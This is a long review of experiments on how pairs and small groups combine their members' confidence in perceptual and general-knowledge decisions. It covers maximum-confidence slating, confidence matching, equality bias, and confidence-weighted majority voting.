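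### Does a persistent gap in ability make a difference?

In the second 2010 experiment, the noise switched unpredictably between the partners, so they could not learn whom to trust. In 2012, Bahrami and colleagues made the difference between partners much easier to notice. They first tested both partners separately, then added noise to the weaker partner's patches on every trial. After each trial, both partners learned who had been right.

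The 15 pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better members (t(14) = −2.34, p = 0.03), which is clearer evidence of harm than the 2010 study provided. The result is surprising because the partners could have avoided the loss by always following whichever of them was right more often. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, which used the same kind of task, attributes disappointing results in earlier pairs to equality bias, the tendency to weigh opinions as if all partners were equally competent.

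Another 15 pairs faced the same inequality but were not allowed to talk. They moved a marker along a line to show their choice and how confident they were on a five-step scale. After seeing each other's markers, they made a joint decision. These pairs did no worse than their better members (t(14) = 1.42, p = 0.17) and had a significantly higher collective benefit than the pairs who talked.

When both partners saw equally clear patches, talking worked better. Pairs who only talked had a clear collective benefit, while the benefit for pairs who only used the marker fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Pairs who did both gained less than pairs who only talked, possibly because rating their confidence distracted them from the discussion.

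These results suggest that the 0.41 limit applies only to partners who compare their confidence and ignore everything else they know about each other. Partners who take account of each other's past accuracy could avoid the loss, although the pairs who talked evidently did not do so.

### Does the benefit depend on words?

In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) repeated the contrast task with communication through touch. The partners could neither see nor hear each other. Each moved a handle left or right to give a private answer. If they disagreed, the experimenters linked the two handles, so each could feel how hard the other was pushing while they moved together towards one answer.

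The researchers analysed 17 pairs. Those with a sensitivity ratio above 0.4 did better than their better members, and those with a ratio below 0.4 did worse. The line relating collective benefit to similarity had a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.66, again close to the predicted 0.71 for both. But only a handful of pairs fell below the threshold, so the evidence that such pairs do worse than their better members is weak. This analysis also uses the better member's sensitivity in both ratios, collective benefit and similarity.

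The partners took about 3 seconds on average to reach a joint decision, compared with about 14 seconds in a sample of the earlier pairs who talked. The person whose answer prevailed had usually started moving first and tended to push harder. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret speed and force as signals of confidence, since people generally respond faster when they are more certain. They argue that the first person to move didn't simply win, because joint decisions took about three times as long as private ones. The extra time suggests some negotiation, but two people pulling in different directions might take longer even without negotiating.

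This study complicates the case for explicit metacognition, because people who can share confidence through the speed and force of a movement may not need to put it into words, or perhaps even to reflect on it. However, the participants may well have noticed that they were unsure and deliberately pushed less hard. The experiment shows that the benefit doesn't depend on language, but it leaves open whether implicit metacognition is enough.

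### Younger pairs and other tasks

In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, Haller, Bang and colleagues (2018) gave a version of the original task to pairs of boys who were friends. They expected adolescents to do worse than adults, because the ability to judge one's own performance is still developing at that age. After excluding pairs in which someone performed close to chance, they had 18 pairs aged 8 to 13 and 16 pairs aged 14 to 17.

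In both age groups, pairs did better on average than their better member. The average collective benefit was 1.13 for the younger pairs (t(17) = 3.29, p = 0.004) and 1.25 for the older ones (t(15) = 4.23, p < 0.001). Given how similar the partners were, the weighted confidence sharing model predicts averages of 1.20 and 1.24. The older pairs therefore did about as well as possible under this model, while the younger pairs fell slightly but significantly short.

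The younger pairs lost their advantage in the second half of the experiment, even though the boys' individual performance did not decline. Haller and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep up a joint activity develops later than the ability to make a joint decision. This conclusion is tentative because the change between the two halves did not differ significantly between the age groups.

All participants in this study were male, as were those in Bahrami and colleagues' 2012 experiments. Haller and colleagues cite two adult studies with similar tasks that found comparable results in male, female and mixed pairs, and another that found no difference between friends and strangers.

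Smell is a harder test, because many people find smells difficult to name or describe. Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025), in *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*, used a standard clinical test in which people sniff pens. Participants had to tell smells apart in one part and identify a smell from a list of options in the other. They took the test alone, then took both parts again several weeks later in 20 pairs. In the pairs, they answered privately, then discussed each item and agreed on a joint answer.

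The researchers had planned in advance to compare the pairs with their better members, and they found no overall benefit in either part (p = 0.21 for telling smells apart and p = 1.00 for identifying them). The pairs did beat the average of their two members, so they did better than if they had picked one member's answer at random, but this is a much easier standard. The better member was also particularly hard to beat here because each part had only 16 items, and the higher of two scores on such a short test is often higher partly by luck.

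The title's "collective benefit" therefore rests on the finding that more similar partners gained more. The best evidence for this comes from the first day's scores, because the researchers measured them weeks before the joint decisions. Similarity in those scores predicted collective benefit for telling smells apart (p = 0.018) but not for identifying them (p = 0.71). Similarity in the second day's scores predicted the benefit for identifying smells (p = 0.005), but the result for telling them apart was just short of significance (p = 0.078).

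Similar partners also settled their disagreements no more successfully than less similar partners did, though they disagreed less often. This fits poorly with weighted confidence sharing, in which a joint decision improves on the private ones by resolving disagreements well. The study supports the idea that two people can help each other with smells, but it does not clearly replicate the visual result.

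Similarity also seems to matter in other kinds of task. *Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* reports that earlier studies found more similar partners gained more in perceptual decisions and in a coordinated movement task. The paper extends this to pairs and groups of three who search a display together. However, partners in such tasks can also gain by dividing the work, so a benefit is not necessarily evidence that they share confidence.

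Studies using general knowledge questions suggest that the benefit of deciding together depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) tested 105 pairs under three conditions: working alone, seeing a partner's answer and confidence rating, and discussing the answer. Accuracy was highest when the partners talked. Two earlier studies with similar questions had found that pairs became more confident but not more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that confidence may have been a poor guide to accuracy on those questions, in which case sharing it would not have helped.

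## Is conversation needed, or is it enough to pick the more confident answer?

The 2010 contrast experiments left open whether the talking pairs gained from the conversation itself or just from finding out who was more confident. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) removed the conversation. Participants answered questions and rated their confidence alone, and Koriat paired them only afterwards, in the data. For each question, he took the more confident answer as the pair's answer, a rule he calls maximum-confidence slating.

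### Pairs who never met

The first study used nearly the same contrast task as the 2010 experiments. Forty students each completed 256 trials and rated their confidence in every answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They all saw the same displays in the same order, so Koriat could compare any two people's answers. One student rated every answer 50%, so Koriat dropped her and the person matched with her. The other 38 formed 19 virtual pairs, whose members were about equally accurate. Koriat also rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. Otherwise, someone who habitually said "95%" might have decided almost all of their pair's answers.

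The more confident answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair. Choosing the more confident answer was more accurate than relying on the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs, and it also worked with the original confidence ratings. When Koriat added a third person to each pair and took the most confident of the three answers, accuracy rose to 71.88%.

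These gains are consistent but small. Picking the more confident answer matters only when partners disagree, which they did on about 99 of the 256 trials. The accuracy figures imply that the more confident person was right on about 56% of those. If two people this accurate made independent errors and reported the strength of their evidence perfectly, weighted confidence sharing would make them about 72.5% accurate on Koriat's displays. Using the ratings therefore gave roughly half of the possible improvement over an average member. Koriat didn't test pairs who talked, so we can't tell from the study whether conversation would have helped more.

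The rule also worked for general knowledge. Sixty students judged which of two European countries had the larger area, or the larger population. Koriat paired the countries at random so that tricky questions would not be overrepresented. The more confident answers were again more accurate than the better member's, by 3.0 percentage points for area and 2.3 for population.

### Questions that most people get wrong

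Koriat then looked at questions where the popular answer is wrong. In two earlier experiments, people had judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. Koriat had deliberately included items that mislead most people. On those items, the more confident answers were right only 19.87% of the time, compared with 26.60% for the better member. The less confident answers did best, at 31.89%.

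| Task | Items | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | All | 67.82% | 69.88% | 64.93% |
| Countries: area | All | 78.44% | 81.44% | 74.93% |
| Countries: population | All | 79.67% | 81.96% | 77.11% |
| Lines and shapes | Most people right | 82.48% | 85.87% | 79.25% |
| Lines and shapes | Most people wrong | 26.60% | 19.87% | 31.89% |
| General knowledge | Most people right | 80.57% | 85.57% | 74.71% |
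| General knowledge | Most people wrong | 23.08% | 19.23% | 26.53% |

The general knowledge questions in the last two rows showed the same reversal, although the loss on the misleading ones was not statistically significant.

Koriat explains the reversal with the self-consistency model of confidence. In this model, a person facing two options samples clues from memory or from what she sees. She chooses the option that most of the clues favour, and the more they agree, the more confident she feels. She can't separately check whether the clues are reliable. People with similar experience draw on much the same clues, so those who choose the popular answer tend to have clues that agree more. Confidence therefore tends to be higher for the answer most people would give, even though nobody knows what the others have said.

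One of Koriat's examples is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70% of the clues people might think of favour Sydney, and that each person samples five. Then 84% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 3.8 of their five clues will support it. The 16% who correctly choose Canberra will have an average of only 3.2 clues supporting their answer. If two people adopt the answer of whichever of them has more supporting clues, and toss a coin when they tie, they will choose Canberra just 10% of the time.

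Suppose the question is whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, and 70% of the clues favour Oslo. The arithmetic is the same, but picking the more confident answer now raises accuracy from 84% to 90%.

In the lighthouse example, errors came from random noise. On a misleading question, the evidence itself points to the wrong answer, and the people who get it right happened to sample unusual clues.

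Someone using the rule usually can't tell which questions are misleading, so its overall accuracy depends on how common they are. In the lines task, 8 of the 40 items were misleading, and the rule still did slightly better than the better member across the whole set, with 71.4% correct against 70.3%. In the shapes task, 16 of the 40 were misleading, and the rule and the better member were about level, at 61.0% and 61.3%. On tasks like these, misleading questions would have to be quite common before the rule did harm overall. The rule is riskier when a group faces a particular question on which its members share an illusion or a false belief.

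### Discussion can make a shared mistake worse

Partners who talk can challenge each other's reasons, so we might expect conversation to help with misleading questions. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with pairs who met in person. The students in 40 pairs compared the lengths of irregular lines, first alone and then together, with no time limit. Half of the 16 items were misleading. A second experiment used true-or-false questions about geography.

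In both experiments, discussion improved accuracy on items that most people get right and reduced it on the misleading ones, in each case by more than simply taking the more confident answer did. Discussion also made people more confident in their wrong answers. Koriat suggests that the partners exchanged arguments as well as confidence. If both relied on the same misleading clues, each might have given the other more reasons for the same mistake.

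Reasoning problems may be different. Koriat discusses a 2014 study by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in which groups tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than someone who was wrong. The person who is right can often show the others why, as with the Wason selection task. This is much harder to do with irregular lines or half-remembered geography facts.

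### Can the rule replace interaction?

Following the more confident person is safest when partners are about equally accurate, as Koriat's virtual partners were. Bang and colleagues asked how the rule would perform when partners differed in ability, and whether it could match real pairs' joint decisions. They reanalysed data from 29 pairs in the 2012 experiments in which both partners saw equally clear patches. Each person had shown his choice and his confidence with the five-step marker. When the partners disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for both. In 14 pairs, he had to rely on the two markers alone. In the other 15, the partners could also talk. Bang and colleagues calculated what maximum-confidence slating would have chosen on the same trials.

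The rule of picking the more confident answer beat the better member only when the worse member had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity. In theory, weighted confidence sharing needs only 41%, but that assumes both partners know how noisy their own perception is and report it on the same scale. When the worse member had more than about 80% of the better one's sensitivity, the pairs' own decisions were no more accurate than the rule's. Below that level, the pairs did better than the rule, and their advantage grew as the partners became less equal.

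The pairs seem to have taken into account how far they could trust each other's confidence. The partner whose confidence better separated his correct answers from his wrong ones tended to win more disagreements, and this explained about 30% of the variation between pairs. However, this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, also rises with performance on the task, as Fleming and Lau warned, so the pairs may simply have favoured the partner who was right more often.

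They apparently didn't need conversation to do this, because Bang and colleagues found no significant differences between the pairs who talked and the pairs who only saw the markers. Every pair received feedback after each trial, so over 256 trials the partners could learn how often each of them was right when they placed a marker at the far end of the line. The rule didn't take the partners' records into account.

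The comparison may still understate the value of talking. Bang and colleagues found that interaction adds nothing for similar partners, but all 29 of their pairs used the marker. The study therefore didn't test talking without the marker, which had worked best in the 2012 comparison.

### Finding words that mean the same to both

To compare their confidence, partners have to express it on a common scale. Each person must decide how strong an impression has to be before moving the marker three steps or saying "very sure", which Bang and colleagues call the mapping problem. Koriat's rescaling is one solution, but it treats every difference in average confidence as a difference in how people use the scale. Some of those differences are justified, since a man with poor eyesight should be less confident than a partner who sees well. Bang and colleagues found that rescaling improved the rule for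 similar partners and made it slightly worse for very dissimilar ones.

People who talk face the same problem with words. In an example from *Investigating Conversational Dynamics* (Fusaroli and Tylén, 2015), one person says she is "almost sure" it was the second display, and the other replies, "I think it could be option 1." It isn't obvious who is more confident. The comparison would have been easier if both had used some version of "sure".

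In *Coming to Terms*, Fusaroli, Bahrami and colleagues (2012) examined whether pairs solve this problem by developing a shared vocabulary. They transcribed the conversations of 16 Danish-speaking pairs doing the contrast task and marked every expression of confidence. As *Joint perceptual decision-making* explains, they sorted these expressions into 35 types, such as variations on "see" and variations on "be sure". They then measured local alignment and global convergence. Local alignment was how likely one partner was to use a type of expression that the other had used in the previous joint decision. Global convergence was the share of all a pair's confidence expressions that belonged to its most common type.

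Pairs whose confidence expressions were more aligned had a larger collective benefit, and convergence on one type of expression strongly predicted this benefit. Pairs who copied more of each other's words overall tended to gain less. This suggests that partners benefited from having comparable ways to say how sure they were, rather than from talking alike. A shared vocabulary can also be quite precise. Bang and colleagues report that the sets of expressions contained 18 items on average, compared with the five steps of the marker.

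The evidence is a correlation across 16 pairs, so it doesn't establish that the shared vocabulary caused the benefit. Pairs who were already working well together may have found it easier to settle on a way of talking. Fusaroli and Tylén later reanalysed the same conversations, which included 1,472 joint decisions. They measured how regular the whole exchange was, treating both partners' speech as a single text. A pair might develop a routine, for example, in which one partner reports what she saw and the other then decides. These regularities predicted collective benefit better than alignment did, and adding alignment didn't improve the prediction. But this analysis covered all the words, as well as intonation and pauses, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result about words for confidence.

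### What the social hypothesis needs

Koriat's results show that pairs can benefit from confidence without conversation, as long as the confidence is informative and someone compares it across people. This is compatible with the supra-personal control hypothesis, which requires people to share information about their own reliability but doesn't require a discussion. Koriat's participants still reported how sure they were, and the experimenter collected the reports, put them on a common scale and chose between the answers. Without an experimenter, two people have to do all this themselves, and a shared vocabulary may be one way to do it.

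How much groups gain by talking seems to depend on the task and the people. In Blanchard and colleagues' general knowledge study, for example, pairs in which both partners tended to be unconfident gained as much from seeing each other's ratings as from talking.

A harder question for the hypothesis is whether people need to report their confidence at all. People generally answer faster when they are more confident, so Bang and colleagues also tried taking the faster of the two answers. Taking the faster answer beat the better member in only five of the 29 pairs and did significantly worse than taking the more confident one. Deliberate reports therefore carried information that speed alone did not. The test put speed at some disadvantage, because a programming error had distorted some of the recorded times and the researchers couldn't adjust for one partner being slower in general. Speed may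 also be more useful when combined with other cues, such as how hard a partner is pushing, which participants could feel in Pezzulo and colleagues' study.

Comparing confidence can even help one person working alone. Koriat had 50 students judge the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and took the more confident of each person's two answers. On items that most people get right, these answers were correct 82.54% of the time, against an average of 81.24% across the two sessions. The more confident answers beat the less confident ones by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points when the two answers came from different people. Koriat attributes the smaller gap to a lack of independence, because one person's two answers correlated at 0.63, while two people's answers correlated at only 0.02. Another person gives a better second opinion, but someone who remembers how sure she was last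 week can use the same rule without telling anyone.

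## Why do people often share confidence badly?

To share confidence well, people must turn a private feeling of confidence into a word or number that a partner reads correctly. This mapping problem is hard to solve without an experimenter to rescale the reports. Bang (2015), in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, gives the example of two football referees who disagree about whether the ball crossed the goal line. One habitually sounds surer than the other, so his opinion prevails even when he is less likely to be right.

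Everyday expressions of confidence don't have fixed meanings. Bang asked 154 people how likely they thought they were to be correct when they used certain phrases in conversation. On average, "pretty sure" meant a higher probability than "not so sure" and a lower one than "absolutely sure", but people attached quite different probabilities to the same phrase. How confident people sound also varies with their profession, personality and culture. The way one person uses a rating scale can also shift. In three experiments, participants gave higher ratings just after a trial on which they had reported high confidence, even after Bang allowed for how clear the current display was and whether they had judged it correctly.

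Partners can't easily solve this problem by reasoning about each other. To interpret Omar's reports precisely, Ruth would need to remember how often he had been right at each level of confidence. If both adjust at once, she also has to guess how he is interpreting her reports, and how he thinks she is interpreting his. Bahrami and colleagues add that speakers tend to overestimate how clear they have been, while listeners tend to interpret what they hear from their own point of view.

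### What a mismatch costs

The formula for weighted confidence sharing assumes that both partners report on the same scale. Suppose instead that Omar multiplies every report by g, overstating his confidence when g is above 1 and understating it when g is below 1. Ruth doesn't correct for this, and the pair still follows the stronger report.

1. Omar's report is now gz₁ and Ruth's is z₂. Their sum has a mean of c(g/σ₁ + 1/σ₂).
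2. Its variance is g² + 1, if their errors are independent.
3. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, as before, gives the pair's slope:

s = (g·s₁ + s₂)/√(g² + 1)

The table shows the result when Ruth's own slope is 1.

| Omar's reports | Pair's slope if Omar's is 0.5 | Pair's slope if Omar's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halved (g = 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| On Ruth's scale (g = 1) | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Doubled (g = 2) | 0.89 | 1.34 |

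Omar's private answers and their order from least to most confident are the same in every row. Only the outcome of disagreements changes. If he is half as sensitive as Ruth, the pair does worse than she does alone once g exceeds 4/3, and if he doubles his reports (g = 2), the pair is about 11% less sensitive than she is. These results hold whether he exaggerates on purpose or habitually sounds sure.

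When the partners are equally sensitive, a mismatch reduces the benefit but can't eliminate it. When one partner is less sensitive, he should understate his confidence. The best value of g is s₁/s₂, which gives a slope of √(s₁² + s₂²), exactly what the pair would achieve by sharing their signals directly. Omar would then take his poorer eyesight into account before he spoke.

### Partners who copy each other's confidence

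Bang's experiments suggest that people use a much simpler solution, called confidence matching, in which partners come to express similar average confidence. In the first experiment, 30 pairs of male students in Tehran did the contrast task both alone and together. They placed a marker up to six steps from the centre of a line to show their answer and their confidence. When they worked together, a screen kept them from communicating in any other way, and the computer took the more confident answer as the pair's. Both partners then found out who had been right.

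The partners' average confidence levels were closer when they worked together than apart (t(29) = 4.20, p < 0.001). After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between their averages was 0.69 together and 0.28 apart. Each person's rating also depended on the partner's rating on the previous trial, but only in the shared task. The partners' accuracy differed slightly more when they worked together, so they hadn't simply become equally good. Their confidence was no higher overall, so they hadn't tried to outbid each other. Two further experiments in Oxford, with 15 pairs each, found similar results over a longer session and with a continuous scale.

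To see when matching helps, Bang estimated how noisy each participant's perception was and calculated how accurate the pair would have been if its members had used the scale differently. Equally accurate partners would have done best with the same average confidence, while unequal partners would have done best if the more accurate one had been more confident. The more accurate partners were slightly more confident, but this difference didn't grow significantly with the difference in accuracy (r = 0.16, p = 0.21). Pairs with more similar accuracy therefore came closer to the best result they could have achieved (r = 0.68, p < 0.001).

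A made-up example shows how matching a partner's confidence can mislead a pair. Suppose the contrast differences follow a normal distribution, and Ruth alone is right 85.2% of the time and Omar 75%, which makes her twice as sensitive. If both report z honestly, the pair will be right 86.0% of the time. Ruth's reports will be 58% stronger than Omar's on average, because she sees better. If Omar raises his by 58% to match, he removes the difference that reflected her better sight, and the pair's accuracy falls to 84.7%, slightly below Ruth's own.

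Matching is still a reasonable strategy for people who don't know which of them is better. They can't tell whether a partner sounds more confident because she sees more or because she always talks that way. Bang found that matching works well when people are poor judges of their relative ability.

People in the experiments had a particular reason to match their partner's confidence, because anyone who consistently reported less would lose almost every disagreement. But Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Niccolo Pescetelli and Nick Yeung in which partners' confidence converged almost immediately, even though they made no joint decisions.

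### Do people change their minds or only their reports?

Omar might report higher confidence because Ruth's certainty persuades him that the task is easy. Or he might feel as unsure as before but report more confidence anyway, to fit in or to have his share of influence. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung call the first reason informational and the second normative in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*. They tried to separate the two reasons in two online experiments, with 29 and 59 participants.

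Participants judged simple displays alongside partners whom they believed to be earlier participants about as good as themselves. A computer actually generated the partners' answers, which were always 80% accurate. The researchers made one partner underconfident and the other overconfident. On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the display before making a final choice. The only drawback was the extra time, so the researchers used how often participants did this to measure their private confidence.

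In one session, participants saw their partners' answers and confidence but received no feedback and made no joint decisions. They matched their partners' confidence, and how often they asked for another look changed accordingly, which suggests that they really felt more or less sure. In the other session, they received feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer counted for the pair. They again matched their partners' confidence, but how often they asked for another look didn't change.

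People can therefore match each other's confidence for either reason. The second session added both feedback and a joint decision rule, so the experiments don't show which one mattered. "Normative" also covers more than a wish to fit in. When partners are equally accurate and the more confident answer wins, matching is a good strategy for the pair.

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues, 2023) complicates this result. The study also used computer-generated partners, with feedback on every trial and the same decision rule. Twelve people took part, then another 15 in a preregistered replication. With a confident partner, participants reported more confidence and answered faster, but they were no more accurate. Their pupils were larger between trials when the partner was unconfident. Since pupils tend to widen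 with uncertainty, Esmaily and colleagues conclude that the partner had changed what participants privately believed.

Under similar conditions, Friedemann and colleagues had found a change only in what people reported. Both measures of private confidence are indirect, since pupils also respond to effort, surprise and arousal, and people may decline another look because they are in a hurry. The safest conclusion is that feedback doesn't reliably protect private confidence from a partner's influence.

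Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that feeling confident and reporting confidence are partly separate processes. In *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020) scanned 28 people as they judged which way a field of dots was moving. Participants had four simulated partners, all as accurate as themselves but with different average confidence, and adjusted their reports to each one. Activity in the lateral frontal pole varied with both the strength of the motion and the partner. It was greatest with very confident and very unconfident partners, who required the largest adjustments. Activity in an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe varied only with the strength of the motion. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the view that people build a public report from a private estimate and the social situation.

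### Treating unequal partners as equals

Ruth could avoid the loss in the table by discounting what Omar says. Equality bias, or treating partners as equally competent, is a failure to do this. It differs from confidence matching, which affects how people express their own confidence rather than how they use a partner's.

Bang reports experiments on this bias from Denmark, Iran and China. In all three countries, partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much they differed in ability, so the better partner relied too much on the other's opinion and the worse partner too little. This happened even when they received explicit feedback about the gap in ability or could earn money for more accurate joint decisions.

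Ignorance and lack of motivation therefore don't fully explain the bias. Friedemann and colleagues mention several social motives that might, such as wanting to keep the group together by balancing influence or wanting to share responsibility. They also cite evidence that young children prefer egalitarian groups. But none of this shows which motive caused the bias in the experiments.

Pairs decide better when the better partner relies more on their own judgment and the worse partner defers more. According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, testosterone made both partners rely more on their own judgment, which was an improvement only for the better partners, and the pairs gained less overall. The researchers expected oxytocin to make both partners more deferential, which would also have reduced the benefit, but they found no such reduction. In an exploratory analysis of the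 period from 49 to 60 minutes after the dose, better partners followed the worse ones less often, and worse partners followed the better ones more often. Because the analysis was exploratory, this result is only suggestive.

### When confidence carries little information

A listener can correct for Omar's habit of doubling his confidence reports, but not for reports that are equally high whether he is right or wrong. Weighted confidence sharing does not account for differences in metacognitive sensitivity.

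Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, tested whether these differences matter when people decide in pairs. Because metacognitive sensitivity tends to rise with accuracy, they kept accuracy constant. For each of the 32 men separately, the computer lowered the target's contrast after correct answers and raised it after errors, so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Each man bet between 20p and £1 on his answer. The partners then saw each other's bets, talked, and agreed on a joint answer and bet.

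Pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity made more accurate joint decisions and improved more on their members' average accuracy. Since everyone was about equally accurate alone, this is good evidence that the quality of confidence matters separately from individual accuracy. However, the finding is a correlation across 16 pairs, and bets depend on people's attitudes to risk as well as their confidence.

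Confidence also changes once partners know whether they agree. In this study, some trials had no target and others showed the two partners targets in different displays, so the researchers could separate the effect of agreement from that of visual evidence. Agreement and disagreement moved the joint bets in opposite directions, and these effects simply added to the effect of what the partners had seen. It makes sense to gain confidence from an independent second opinion, but agreement is weaker evidence when both partners relied on the same misleading clue, as on Koriat's difficult items.

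### Learning without being told who was right

Feedback lets partners learn how reliable each other's confidence reports are, but for many real decisions it never comes or comes years later. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that shared confidence can then substitute for feedback, because a partner's certainty is some evidence about which answer was right. This might explain how, with practice, pairs without feedback can catch up to pairs that receive it.

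The substitute is only as good as the partner's calibration. In Friedemann and colleagues' session without feedback, the overconfident and underconfident partners were equally accurate, yet how sure participants felt seems to have depended on which partner they had. Two people relying on each other this way could converge on a level of confidence that is wrong for both.

Conversation gives people other information to use. For a general knowledge study, Blanchard and colleagues chose 210 people whose confidence was generally either high or low across several kinds of test. Each pair had two confident members, two unconfident members, or one of each. Nobody learned who was right. After seeing a partner's answer and rating, participants answered again on their own, whereas pairs who talked had to agree on an answer.

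Partners' confidence converged quickly whether they talked or only saw each other's ratings. Stronger matching predicted larger gains in accuracy when partners only saw the ratings, but not when they talked. Talking still led to the highest accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues measured matching by comparing partners' confidence before and after they interacted on the same question, whereas Bang used the average ratings people gave before seeing their partner's answer. The study therefore shows that becoming equally confident about a particular question doesn't explain what people gain from discussing it, but a shared scale could still help them.

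One likely explanation is that people who talk can ask for reasons. Bang and Frith (2017) argue in *Making better decisions in groups* that discussion lets people reassess how reliable an opinion is by examining the evidence behind it, and that a well-argued opinion usually persuades more than one merely stated with confidence. This would fit another of Blanchard and colleagues' results, that pairs with at least one highly confident member gained more from talking than from seeing ratings. A high rating may reflect either knowledge or temperament, and a partner who can talk can try to find out which by asking "How do you know?"

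## How should a larger group weigh its members' confidence?

When two people disagree, the most they can do with their confidence is follow the surer one. In a group of three, two members who are fairly sure may together outweigh one who is very sure. The simplest way to settle such cases is to ignore confidence and count votes.

The French mathematician Condorcet analysed majority voting in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, applies to a question with two possible answers. It assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11, and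 about 98% in a group of 101.

Two people who join a group of 2m + 1 can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote with the losing side.

1. They spoil a correct decision if m + 1 of the original members were right and both newcomers are wrong. This has a probability of K·p^(m+1)·(1 − p)^m·(1 − p)², where K is the number of ways to pick m people from 2m + 1.
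2. They rescue a wrong decision if only m of the original members were right and both newcomers are right. This has a probability of K·p^m·(1 − p)^(m+1)·p².
3. Dividing the second by the first leaves p/(1 − p), which is above 1 whenever p is above one half. Rescues are therefore more common than spoiled decisions.

The argument fails if the newcomers are less accurate than the people already there. In a group whose members are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, all three are right on 32.4% of questions, the best member and exactly one other on 43.2%, and only the two weaker members on 3.6%. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best member alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better.

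### Weighing each vote by its odds

A group that knows how likely each member is to be right can decide more accurately than by majority vote. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be correct at the start, and each member is as accurate when A is correct as when B is.

1. A member with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for A if A is true as if B is true. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and her vote for B divides them by the same number.
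2. If the members' errors are independent, the group can multiply all these factors together.
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each vote gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), known as its log-odds, and the group chooses the answer with the larger total.

This rule is right at least as often as any other under these assumptions, because it picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) calls it confidence weighted majority voting when the values of p are the members' own confidence ratings. For two people, it amounts to maximum-confidence slating.

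In the example, the best member's odds of being right are 9 to 1, which gives a weight of 2.20, the natural logarithm of the odds. The others' odds are 1.5 to 1, so their weights are 0.41 each. If both weaker members oppose the best one, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, still in favour of the best member. The weighted vote therefore always follows that person and is right 90% of the time. The other two can't change the decision, but they affect how sure the group should be, from 80% when both disagree with the best member to 95% when both agree. If the weaker members were each right 80% of the time, their combined odds when they agreed would be 16 to 1, enough to overrule the best member, and the group's accuracy would rise to 92.8%.

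These weights work badly when people overstate their confidence, because the weights rise steeply near certainty. A report of "90%" gets a weight of 2.2, "99%" gets 4.6, and "100%" gets an infinite weight. If one of the members who are right 60% of the time says "99%" every time, she outweighs the other two combined and decides every question. The group's accuracy then falls to 60%, far below that of a simple majority.

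Meyen and colleagues tested whether real groups weigh opinions this way. Seven groups of three students watched red and blue disks flash by on separate laptops. A computer chose the colours as if by tossing either a fair coin or one that came up red 60% of the time. Each student saw a different sequence from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Each guessed which coin it was and gave their confidence as a percentage, and then the group agreed on a joint answer.

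The groups chose the answer that the disks favoured on 76.2% of trials. The weighted vote, calculated from the students' private ratings, also scored 76.2%, and a simple majority scored 66.7%. The advantage over a simple majority would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers designed half of the trials so that one confident member should outweigh the other two. The groups seemed to weigh their members somewhat more equally than the formula requires, which fits the equality bias seen in pairs. However, there were only seven groups, and the evidence was mixed. The groups were also less confident in their joint answers than the calculation justified.

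Örnólfsson, Ahrens and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making*, extended this model to people who talk but then answer separately. Ten groups of three Danish speakers answered general knowledge questions, discussed them in quiet or amid loud recorded speech, and then answered again in private. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that the groups' results differed substantially between quiet and noise. The new model estimates how much each person's final confidence depends on each member's initial log-odds. If everyone's ratings are well calibrated, people should give all three members' log-odds the same weight, including their own, because the ratings already account for differences in reliability. Equality bias is therefore a mistake only when people are weighing votes or badly calibrated reports.

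### When people make the same mistakes

People who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistakes. For example, two radiologists may both misread the same blurred X-ray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes of shared error, such as a witness everyone has heard, a common way of thinking, or a noisy room.

When members rely on the same source, multiplying their odds counts the same evidence more than once. In the example where two members with 80% accuracy overrule one with 90%, if the two always give the same answer because they share a source, the odds that they are right are only 4 to 1. The other member's odds are 9 to 1, so the group should follow that member. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists made this kind of error when they treated an AI system's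 predictions as independent of their own information.

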